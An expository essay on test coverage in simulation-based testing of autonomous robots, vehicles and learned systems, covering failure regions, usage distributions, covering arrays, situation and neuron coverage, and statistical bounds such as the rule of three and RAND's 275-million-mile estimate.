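# Test coverage of possibility space: simulation-based testing of AI systems and the limits of evolutionary search

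## What is a possibility space, and what does it mean for tests to cover it?

Simulation-based testing means running a system in an artificial world to learn how it will behave in the real one. Simulated collisions hurt nobody, and a computer can run millions of tests. But a complex system can encounter far more situations than even millions of tests contain, so anyone who judges it safe is inferring how it will behave in untested situations from how it behaved in tested ones. The strength of that inference depends partly on which situations the testers sampled, which engineers discuss under the term "coverage".

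"Coverage" has several meanings, which can give very different results for the same tests. Suppose a company builds a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along city pavements, and tests it in a simulator. The engineers vary twelve parameters, each with ten settings: daylight, rain, wetness of the surface, slope, pavement width, number of pedestrians, their walking speed, parcel weight, battery charge, dirt on the camera, error in the satellite positioning and delay on the wireless link. One complete choice of settings is a configuration, and the set of all configurations that could occur is the possibility space. Here it contains 10¹² (a trillion) configurations, but the company only has time for a million runs. At one second per run, a million runs take less than twelve days, while a trillion would take about 31,700 years.

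Even a trillion is too low, because real daylight has more than ten levels and the list of twelve leaves out whatever the engineers failed to think of, such as dogs on long leads. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of a car overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no written requirement mentions that situation, tests based on the requirements may never include it. Engineers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they intend the system to work. The robot's might exclude ice and stairs. *SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing driving data, defines coverage relative to this domain and notes that exposing a system to every unsafe event is usually impractical. Simulation fidelity, or how closely the simulator reproduces the conditions that affect the robot's behaviour on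 a real street, also matters, but we assume for now that it is perfect.

### Failure regions and real use

In some of the trillion configurations, the robot may do what the tests are meant to rule out, such as roll off the kerb into traffic. These configurations form its failure region. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes such regions by their size, as a proportion of all possible inputs, and by their shape, which may be a block, a strip or a scatter of isolated points. Both are fixed before testing begins, but the tester doesn't know them.

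The chance that random tests find a failure depends heavily on the shape of the failing region. Suppose the robot slides off the kerb whenever slope, wetness and parcel weight are each at one of their top two settings. That block takes up 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the space, or 0.8%, which is eight billion configurations. A million random runs would land in it about 8,000 times. If the slide needs one exact setting of all twelve parameters, the same million runs have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Failures seem to form blocks and strips more often than isolated points. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) cites several independent studies in which failing inputs clustered together. It is less clear whether this holds for language models. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a change of wording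 can alter a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same. When that happens, a passed test is only weak evidence that the model would pass similar tests.

A large failure region need not cause many failures. That depends on the usage distribution, which records how often each configuration occurs when the system is in real use (software engineers call it the operational profile). In a simple case, with a fixed program and an accurate judge of what counts as failure, the two combine into one sum:

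probability of failure = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here x runs over all configurations, P(x) is how often x occurs in use, and F(x) is 1 inside the failure region and 0 outside it. Suppose 5% of deliveries in a hilly, rainy city fall in the slippery block, compared with one in 100,000 in a flat, dry city. The failure probability is then 5,000 times higher in the first city, even though the robot, its software and its eight billion failing configurations are the same in both.

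The number of bugs found or fixed is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites an older study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

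Nobody can write down a trillion probabilities. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, divides the possible demands into a limited number of groups by features such as task type and difficulty, and gives each group one probability. The groups should include unusual cases, even though it is tempting to leave them out at this stage. A text from the National Academies Press treats it as a basic statistical principle that the description of a population must include infrequent and exceptional cases as well as typical ones.

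### Three meanings of coverage

Configuration coverage is the share of the possibility space that the tests have tried. For the robot, it is one in a million if no run repeats another. This figure is not much help, since doubling the number of runs would raise it only to two in a million.

Most testers therefore work with checklist coverage. They adopt a coverage criterion, a finite list of items that the tests must exercise, and report the share of items exercised. The simplest list for the robot contains every setting of every parameter, which makes 120 items. Stricter lists contain every pair of settings, or every triple. Testers of self-driving cars use other kinds of lists. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) separates coverage of scenarios (how a scene develops over time), of situations (the vehicle's circumstances)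 and of requirements.

Usage coverage is the share of real use that falls in configurations the tests have tried. Calculating it requires an estimate of how often each configuration occurs in real use, and for a new product that estimate is often a guess.

To see the three measures come apart, suppose that 95% of real deliveries happen with every parameter at one of three everyday settings: bright, dry, nearly flat, lightly loaded and so on. Three settings for each of twelve parameters make 3¹², or 531,441, everyday configurations. Now compare three sets of tests:

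- The sweep has ten runs. Run 1 puts every parameter at its lowest setting, run 2 puts every parameter at the next one up, and run 10 puts them all at the top.
- The scatter has a million different configurations, drawn at random from the whole space.
- The replay has a million runs copied from delivery logs. It includes all 531,441 everyday configurations, many of them more than once, and nothing else.

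| Test set | Configurations tried | Checklist of 120 settings | Real use | Real use weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 1 in 100 billion | 100% | almost none | almost none |
| Scatter | 1 in a million | 100% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |
| Replay | about 1 in 2 million | 30% | 95% | about 2% |

The sweep satisfies the whole checklist with ten runs, but none of them resembles an ordinary delivery, because the sweep combines conditions that never occur together, such as brilliant sunshine and a cloudburst. The scatter covers real use no better. Each configuration has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, so on average the scatter covers a millionth of real use, however that use is distributed. On average, only about half a run falls among the everyday configurations.

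The last column accounts for harm by weighting each configuration by how often it occurs times how bad a failure there would be. If the worst outcome of an everyday delivery is a late parcel, with a severity of 1, and the worst outcome in the remaining 5% of deliveries is an injured pedestrian, with a severity of 1,000, then everyday deliveries account for 0.95 of a total weight of 50.95. The replay, which covers 95% of what the robot will do, therefore covers about 2% of the total weight.

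Vehicle researchers build this kind of weighting into their test plans. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the ranges of five parameters, including speed and approach angle, into bins and adds a coverage score that weights combinations by how safety-critical they are. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) first looks for the smallest set of scenarios that meets a checklist, including boundary values, and then adds samples where the risk is high. The weights are judgements, and valuing an injury differently would change the replay's score.

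The right measure depends on what the tests are for. Zhao separates debug testing, which is meant to find failures so that engineers can remove their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how well the system will perform in its anticipated use. Zhao compares them to driving lessons and the driving test. A learner who practises only hill starts may improve fast, but how often she stalls in those lessons does not predict how often she will stall in a year of ordinary driving. The sweep and the scatter suit debug testing. The replay is much better evidence of how the robot will perform on next month's deliveries, but it would not reveal whether the robot is lethal in the rain.

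Covering more of a checklist does not guarantee finding more faults. Hawkins and Alexander sorted road maps for a simulated car into 216 cells by dividing each of three distances into six levels, and planted seven faults in the car's controller. A coverage-guided generator, which discarded any map whose cell already held one, filled about 80% of the cells, while a random generator with the same computing time filled 36%. Both exposed all seven faults, though each guided map revealed slightly more faults on average (5.05 against 4.50). The experiment was not a hard test of coverage, because the planted faults were chosen to be easy to trigger and about a third of runs ended in an accident even without one. Still, it illustrates an assumption behind every coarse checklist, that all the situations in one cell provoke the same faults, so one test can stand for the rest.

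### Why not test everything?

Even software that doesn't have to deal with messy streets can have too many possible behaviours to test completely. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated the number of possible behaviours for a simple kind of goal-directed program called a belief, desire and intention (BDI) agent. Such an agent has a few ready-made plans for each goal. For example, it can get home by train, bicycle or bus. Some steps of a plan are themselves goals with their own plans, so the program forms a tree. To achieve a goal, the agent must complete every step of at least one of that goal's plans.

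A goal with two plans, each a single action, can succeed in two ways. If the agent tries the other plan when one fails, as these agents normally do, the goal can succeed in four ways, because either plan may work first or after the other has failed. It can fail altogether in two ways. A larger goal might have two plans, each containing two of these small goals with an action before, between and after them. This larger goal can succeed in 8 ways without retries and 1,024 with them. Adding another layer in the same way raises these figures to 128 and 6,332,669,231,104.

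That last program is still tiny, with 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run in which nothing fails uses only 13 of those actions. But the program can fail in about 18 trillion ways. Testing all its behaviours at a thousand per second would take nearly 800 years. By comparison, an ordinary program of 62 statements without loops has at most about 7 billion paths.

These trees are artificially regular, and Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that their analysis is somewhat pessimistic. They therefore also counted the behaviours of a real tree, a workflow with 57 goals at the carmaker Daimler. It has 294,912 successful behaviours without retries. With retries it has between 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰, depending on how many actions each plan contains. These counts are too low in one respect, because they treat two runs along the same path as one behaviour even if the variables have different values.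 They therefore leave out variation like that in the robot's twelve parameters.

Retrying also makes the agent dependable. Consider a tree three layers deep, with three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, where each action fails 5% of the time. The top goal fails in 72% of runs without retries and in 0.81% with them, while the number of successful behaviours rises from 1.6 million to about 10¹⁰⁷. The remaining failures are enormously varied and individually very unlikely, so they are hard to find by running the program.

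Branch coverage takes far fewer tests, because they only have to follow every branch of the program at least once, rather than every complete path through it. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) puts the number at 141 for the agent with 62 actions. Software engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and there is good reason to want more for agents, because what a plan does may depend on what happened before it. A robot that tries the side street after ten minutes stuck at a kerb has less battery than one that went there directly. All 141 tests can therefore pass without any of them including the sequence that causes a failure.

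### Evolution as a search

Nobody can try everything, so a person or process has to select what to try. The engineers who listed twelve parameters and picked settings planned their search using a model of the space. Biological evolution has explored a vast space without one, and its vocabulary appears throughout the literature on testing.

A genotype is a heritable sequence, such as an organism's DNA, and a phenotype is the form or function that it produces. Each possible genotype is a configuration. Even a short protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A fitness landscape assigns a reproductive success to every configuration. The geneticist Sewall Wright popularised the idea in 1932, picturing success as height on a map, so that natural selection drives populations uphill. A population going uphill can get stuck on a local optimum, a configuration that is better than all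 its neighbours but worse than some others further away. In the robot's space, each configuration has 108 neighbours, one for each way of changing a single parameter, and a search that accepts only improvements stops when none of them scores higher. Some biologists think the picture is as misleading as it is helpful, because a map has two dimensions and real genotypes have thousands.

Evolution is relevant to test coverage in three ways. First, it can be used to generate tests. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps those that score well. If the candidates are street scenes, and a scene scores higher the closer the robot comes to hitting someone, the algorithm can turn harmless scenes into near-collisions over the generations. Winikoff and Cranefield mention this as a possible way to get more out of a limited number of tests. Second, fossils and genomes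 record which designs natural evolution has produced over several billion years. Third, some people propose evolving AI agents in simulated worlds and testing them there, in the hope that their behaviour will be informative about more advanced systems outside the simulation.

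## How do testers map the space, and what do coverage scores show?

The robot's engineers chose its twelve parameters and the ten settings of each, and every coverage score they report depends on those choices. In aviation, the regulator wants to see the reasoning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires applicants to show that their tests of a machine-learning component cover its whole ODD, but leaves open how they should show it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure with five steps:

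1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions. The type and the intensity of precipitation, for example, can become one parameter.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only shows up in statistics.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
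5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test, list the empty ones, write tests for those and count again.

Stefani and colleagues tried this on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the climb rate of each aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the system's previous advice (9 options). These give 55,296,000 combinations. They then assumed that the other aircraft flies level and left out the previous advice, which reduced the total to 192,000.

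Physics reduced the number further. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close only a limited gap in the time it has left. The largest altitude difference that can still end in a near-collision is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

where τ is the time until the aircraft are closest, 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near-collision and 1,500 feet is the largest difference in the ODD. With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. Stefani and colleagues removed every combination beyond the limit, along with encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416.

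The engineers had 1.97 million records from earlier simulations, but these covered just 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%). The engineers had used physics to rule out combinations that didn't matter, which left 76,416, and the records covered 2,001 of those (2.62%). More than two-thirds of the covered combinations didn't matter. The low score is no surprise, because the earlier simulations had other purposes. The engineers can now turn each of the 74,415 remaining combinations that have no records into a new test.

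Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative because it keeps every combination that might matter for safety. This is true of the altitude limit, as long as the other aircraft flies level. But most of the reduction came from setting two variables aside, which shrank the space by a factor of 288. The altitude limit and the exclusion of diverging encounters together removed only 60% of the combinations they applied to. VerticalCAS could score perfectly on the 76,416 combinations and still sometimes give bad advice because of what it advised a second earlier. Leaving out diverging encounters is also debatable, since a wrong instruction to a pilot could bring two diverging aircraft back together.

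The robot's engineers face the same trade-offs. Merging rain with surface wetness leaves eleven parameters and 100 billion combinations, which is still far too many. If they also divide each parameter into three bins, only 3¹¹, or 177,147, combinations remain, and a million runs can test each one five times. A score of 100% is now easy to reach, but each combination represents more than half a million of the finer ones. Merging rain with wetness also means that no test will include the wet pavement under a clear sky that follows a shower. Stefani and colleagues recommend temporarily splitting merged parameters again to see whether new dangerous behaviour appears.

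A combination counts as covered once a single test has fallen inside it, but that test may miss a fault. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by the software engineer Jeffrey Voas, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches an observable output. Covering a combination meets only the first condition. For example, a robot that misjudges its grip on a wet slope might slide two centimetres, stop by luck and pass the test.

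### Common and rare combinations

A map of bins also gives a combination that occurs every morning the same weight as one that occurs once a century. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the program's accuracy is 90.7%.

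Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every combination of settings on the map. Engineers specify only how often each setting occurs and how the settings depend on each other (it is usually warmer in summer, for instance), and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can then draw tests in proportion to how often each combination occurs in real use, and use classical statistics to calculate how many tests they need.

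Wiesbrock goes further and argues that without such probabilities, the results of combinatorial tests on AI systems are not valid. That is fair if the aim is to estimate accuracy, but even then coverage matters. Both testers could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is, but only because each had tested both animals.

Wiesbrock also argues that engineers learn little from individual failures of a learned system, because they cannot fix it by finding a faulty line of code. But they can retrain it, and a map of untested combinations can help them choose the data. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment in which researchers adapted an image classifier to a new environment by adding a few images from that environment to its training data. The classifier's accuracy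 improved more when the researchers chose images that contained missing combinations of conditions than when they chose the same number at random.

### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing generalises the checklists of pairs and triples. It requires the tests to include every combination of settings for every group of t parameters, where t is a small number such as two or three. A set of tests that does this is called a covering array of strength t.

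A tutorial from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, gives the example of ten on/off switches, which have 1,024 possible settings in all. There are 120 ways to pick three of the switches, and each group of three has eight possible settings, so the checklist for t = 3 has 960 items. Thirteen tests cover all 960, because each test sets all ten switches and so covers 120 items.

The reduction in tests grows with the size of the system. *Combinatorial Testing*, a set of slides by Kuhn from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a system with 34 switches, which has 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) possible settings. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 for any four.

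A short calculation shows why so few tests are enough. There are 5,984 ways to pick three switches out of 34, so the checklist has 47,872 items. A random test has a one-in-eight chance of including any particular item. After n random tests, the expected number of missing items is

47,872 × (7/8)ⁿ

which falls below one at 81 tests. If the average set of 81 random tests misses less than one item, some sets must miss none at all, so a covering array of 81 tests has to exist, and clever algorithms get the number down to 33. Doubling the number of switches to 68 raises the first figure only from 81 to 97, while the number of settings of the whole system rises from 17 billion to about 300 billion billion. As Lanus and Freeman put it, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, provided that t and the number of settings per parameter stay the same.

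The formula also shows that 33 random tests would include nearly 99% of the items, so by this standard the designed array adds only a guarantee of including the last 1%.

Covering arrays for the robot are larger, because its parameters have ten settings each. Any three parameters have 1,000 combinations and each run contains only one of them, so an array of strength three needs at least 1,000 runs. The minimum rises tenfold each time the strength t goes up by one, and at t = 6 it is a million runs, the company's whole budget. An array of strength three is certain to find the slide off the kerb, because it includes all eight combinations of slope, wetness and parcel weight that cause the slide. It may miss a failure that needs one exact setting of all twelve parameters.

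### How many parameters does a failure need?

A covering array of strength t therefore relies on the assumption that failures involve no more than t parameters. For conventional software, evidence suggests that the number is low. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all the software failures in thousands of reports involved interactions among at most six variables. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of failures, and a pair of parameters caused another 30%. Almost 90% involved no more than three parameters.

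The article calls these results suggestive rather than conclusive. One reason for caution is that the records contain only failures that somebody noticed. If the robot had a fault that appeared only at exact settings of seven parameters, it would affect one configuration in ten million, so few people would ever encounter it, let alone trace it to its cause. The lack of seven-way failures in the records is therefore good evidence that such failures are rare in use, but much weaker evidence that the software has no such faults.

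No comparable limit is known for learned systems, and Lanus and Freeman give some reasons to doubt that the old one applies. Engineers generally use machine learning because no single feature predicts the right answer, so the model learns combinations of features. Testers may not know in advance which conditions affect its performance. How often a combination appears in the training data also matters, but a covering array only ensures that it appears at least once.

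Testers can still measure combinations without assuming a limit. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, point out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the t-way combinations, even if nobody designed it to. Lanus and Freeman apply the same measure to training data. Their toy example is a dataset of four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) with three features: whether the animal has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. The dataset contains 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values, a score of 83%. The score gives equal weight to the two missing pairs, which are hair without live birth (as in the platypus) and ocean life without live birth (as in most fish).

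Some evidence suggests that these gaps predict where a model will perform poorly. Lanus and Freeman report that a classifier trained on images of planes in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while one trained on the northern images did equally well on both. The northern images contained more of the pairs of conditions found in the southern images than the southern images did of the northern pairs. In another experiment, on a modified set of handwritten digits, a model performed worse on test images with combinations that its training data lacked. To find out which features matter, researchers can leave one combination out of the training data, train a new model from scratch and compare its results on images with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, the hour of the day and the type of landscape made a difference, but the maximum viewing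 angle did not.

These experiments show that low-order combinations matter, but they leave open whether higher-order ones do too. The answer probably depends on what counts as a parameter. If the parameters are fog, distance and time of day, most failures of an image classifier might well involve only a few of them. If the parameters are pixels, there is no reason to expect this. Wiesbrock mentions a famous example of a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon. Researchers had changed almost every pixel of the photograph by an amount too small to see, so the error came from thousands of tiny changes acting together. It is even harder to say what counts as a parameter when testing a language model.

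### Does situation coverage find more faults?

Many of the dangers to a robot come from what people and vehicles are doing around it. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed measuring the range of external situations in which testers have tried a robot. They imagine a courier robot that crashes through a garden fence because something on an ice-cream van's roof looks like a weapon. A second robot leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and skids towards a crowd of children because it mistakes snow for ordinary grass. Testers could run every line of the second robot's code without discovering the problem, since no line deals with snow.

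Testers can count situations in two ways. On a "macro" measure, they check the map before the run and count parked cars as covered if it contains one. On a "micro" measure, they watch the run and count only what the robot does, such as overtaking the parked car. Alexander and colleagues warn that macro measures are easy to game. A set of easy maps can include every kind of object without ever challenging the robot.

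In the first experiment, Hawkins and Alexander found that guided tests covered far more situations than random ones but exposed no more of the planted faults. When they varied coverage from about 38% to 68%, it explained only about 17% of the variation in how many runs revealed a fault.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a more realistic simulator called CARLA. Their car meets another at a T-junction, in one of twelve ways, under eight conditions such as fog, rain and road friction, each divided into six bins. The test generator counts how often it has used each bin and favours the neglected ones. Without planted faults, the car crashed in 30 of 100 runs under both guided and random testing. Tahir and Alexander then planted three faults, one at a time, and counted the additional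 crashes per 100 runs:

| Planted fault | Random tests | Coverage-guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Car must be 95% certain before it recognises a vehicle | 39 | 28 |
| Car ignores vehicles away from the centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Car reacts only to vehicles that are extremely close | 10 | 7 |

Random tests did slightly better on every fault, though with so few runs the differences could be due to chance. Tahir and Alexander see the advantage of guided testing in its coverage. It spread its runs fairly evenly over the twelve encounters, whereas random testing covered some so rarely that their failure rate came out at 100%. An even spread makes the rates easier to compare, but it gives only about eight runs per encounter, and three crashes in eight runs are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

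Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with milder versions, such as requiring the car to be 80% certain instead of 95% (the normal value was 70%). They expected coverage-guided tests to do better, but random tests again revealed more. In one case, the guided tests produced fewer crashes with a planted fault (27) than without it. Proma and Alexander attributed this to the car's simple software and single camera. It also suggests that chance variation was large compared with the effect of the fault.

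The experiments' design may explain much of the disappointing result. The generator in the T-junction tests balanced each condition separately, so its checklist had only 60 items (12 encounters and 48 bins). If the random generator chose evenly, its chance of missing a given encounter in 100 runs was (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 6,000. Both methods would almost certainly have covered the whole checklist. Finding the fault also didn't require an unusual combination of conditions, because a car whose confidence threshold for detection is too high will miss other vehicles in many kinds of weather.

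Coverage should help more when a fault appears only in particular situations, and Hawkins and Alexander found some sign of this. Two of their seven faults appeared only when the car was overtaking. Guided testing raised the share of runs that exposed these two by 16 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 points for the others. Hawkins and Alexander think this is because the guided maps tended to involve longer journeys, with more opportunities to overtake.

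Proma and Alexander give another reason to measure coverage, based on safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A search for the worst failures may find more of them, but its results do not show how thoroughly it explored the space. Research on the idea has continued with work such as *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (2025), which combines a grid of situations with probabilities.

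### Coverage inside a neural network

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers the conditions outside a neural network, not what happens inside it. Two scenes that look different to an engineer may produce almost the same internal activity, while similar scenes may produce very different activity. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network.

The simplest such measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test activates. Wiesbrock traces it to Pei and colleagues and compares it to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. Later versions also measure how strongly a neuron responds relative to its neighbours, or whether the tests exercise how simple features combine into complex ones. All of these measures are attractive because nobody has to list weather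 conditions or road layouts.

But the comparison with ordinary code is weak. If no test runs a line of code, an error in it will go unnoticed. A neuron rarely contains an error by itself, because its effect depends on what thousands of others are doing. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but a handful of varied images might activate each neuron at least once. Those images would get a perfect score for much the same reason that ten runs could cover all 120 of the robot's settings.

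In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural. This is evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but it is consistent with Wiesbrock's milder view that measures of this kind can point to systematic errors, though they cannot establish that a system is fit for its purpose.

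### Dimensions that nobody listed

ISO 21448, an international standard on road vehicle safety, distinguishes hazardous scenarios that engineers know about from those they don't, which make up the "unknown unsafe" area. Snow was in this area for the imaginary courier robot. A coverage score cannot show how large the area is, because the score is a percentage of the scenarios on the list.

Suppose the robot's engineers have built a covering array of strength three and have therefore tested all 220,000 combinations of three settings. They then realise that every run so far had no dogs on long leads, so they add the number of these dogs as a thirteenth parameter with ten settings, from zero to nine. The checklist now has 286,000 items, of which the existing tests cover 226,600. The score has dropped from 100% to 79%, although neither the tests nor the robot has changed. Other omissions are harder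 to fix by adding a parameter. All twelve original parameters describe a single robot on a single street, so no combination of them includes two hundred robots calling the same human operator for help at once.

How people divide up a list also affects the score. *SCOUT* assesses driving data against 95 types of conflict from a large study of human drivers. Seventeen are rear-end conflicts between vehicles going the same way, and four are head-on conflicts. If a company reported the percentage of types covered, rear-end conflicts would count for over four times as much as head-on ones because the list divides them more finely. A list based on human drivers may also omit mistakes that only a machine would make.

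A coverage score can fall as the tests improve. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing*, simulated pedestrians try to step into a car's path while leaving it just enough room to avoid them, and each test ends as soon as one succeeds. When there were only a few pedestrians, the more sophisticated ones produced more of these useful encounters but lower situation coverage, because their tests ended sooner and contained fewer situations.

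Alexander and colleagues think that drawing up the list is worthwhile in itself, because it makes people consider cases they would otherwise forget. They also hope that analysts who describe the world in general terms will have different blind spots from the programmers. But they insist that a criterion needs a theory to justify letting one test stand for a whole group of situations. They suggest basing this theory on an abstract model of the robot, a step-by-step refinement of a general description of its environment, or experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems. They acknowledge that experience may not help much, because autonomous robots resemble neither human workers nor traditional software.

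## What can be inferred about configurations that no test reached?

The robot's million runs leave almost all of its trillion configurations untried, even with a better checklist. Testers can still learn something about the rest by taking a random sample, as pollsters do with voters. They can use the sample to estimate how often the robot will fail in use, but not to identify which untried configurations it will fail in.

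### When no test fails

Suppose the robot fails on a proportion p of real deliveries. The testers simulate n deliveries and pick each one independently from the usage distribution. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Testers usually reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

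(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million runs without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails on fewer than three deliveries in a million. That may not be good enough. A fleet that makes 20,000 deliveries a day could still have a failure every 17 days.

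The formula does not include the number of possible configurations. If the engineers added a hundred more parameters, configuration coverage would fall to almost zero, but a million clean runs would still support the same claim.

The 95% describes the test rather than the robot, and means that a robot that fails more often than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This protection disappears if the company can keep submitting new versions. If it submits twenty versions that each fail exactly three times in a million, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

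### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that the tests come from the usage distribution. The scatter, a million configurations picked evenly from the whole space, does not meet it. Suppose a robot fails in all 531,441 everyday configurations but no others, and so fails on 95% of real deliveries. It would still have a 59% chance of passing the scatter without a failure, because the scatter includes, on average, only about half of one everyday configuration. The rule of three still holds for the scatter, but it limits the share of all configurations that fail, and three in a million of those is more than enough to include all the everyday ones.

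The usage distribution can also change after the test. In the flat, dry city, one delivery in 100,000 falls in the slippery block of slope, wetness and parcel weight. If the company samples 100,000 deliveries there, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the block, and the company would then correctly claim a failure rate below three in 100,000. When it moves the same robot to the hilly, rainy city, the robot fails on 5% of deliveries, over 1,600 times the claimed limit.

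Runs in a simulator can easily fail to be independent. If the million runs use only 1,000 street maps, and whether the robot fails depends mostly on the map, the testers effectively have a sample of 1,000. They can claim only that fewer than three maps in 1,000 cause failures.

A person or program must also recognise each failure when it happens. If the simulator's checks catch only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. The robot must also stay the same throughout. If an engineer fixes a fault or updates the software, the count of clean runs strictly speaking starts again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different robot.

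### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the autonomous cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

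This is the easiest version of the question, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars are 20% safer than people (with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real):

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
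|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are harder to detect. For cars that are only 5% safer, meeting the last requirement for deaths would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet. Human driving would also change in that time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

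Crashes are common enough to measure, so a company might use them to estimate deaths. This also assumes that a crash involving an autonomous car is as likely to kill someone as a crash caused by a person. Software that prevents parking scrapes but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would violate this assumption.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Derek Jones quotes a defence of the RAND argument by Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability. The calculation Strigini defends assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, and it applies only to someone whose sole evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Car makers have other evidence, and Kalra and Paddock recommend several kinds, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios. But they doubt that even these will establish whether the cars are safe before they go on sale. RAND's *With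 Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the safety of autonomous cars accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

### Life-critical software

Aircraft control software has to meet a much stricter standard than a human driver. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

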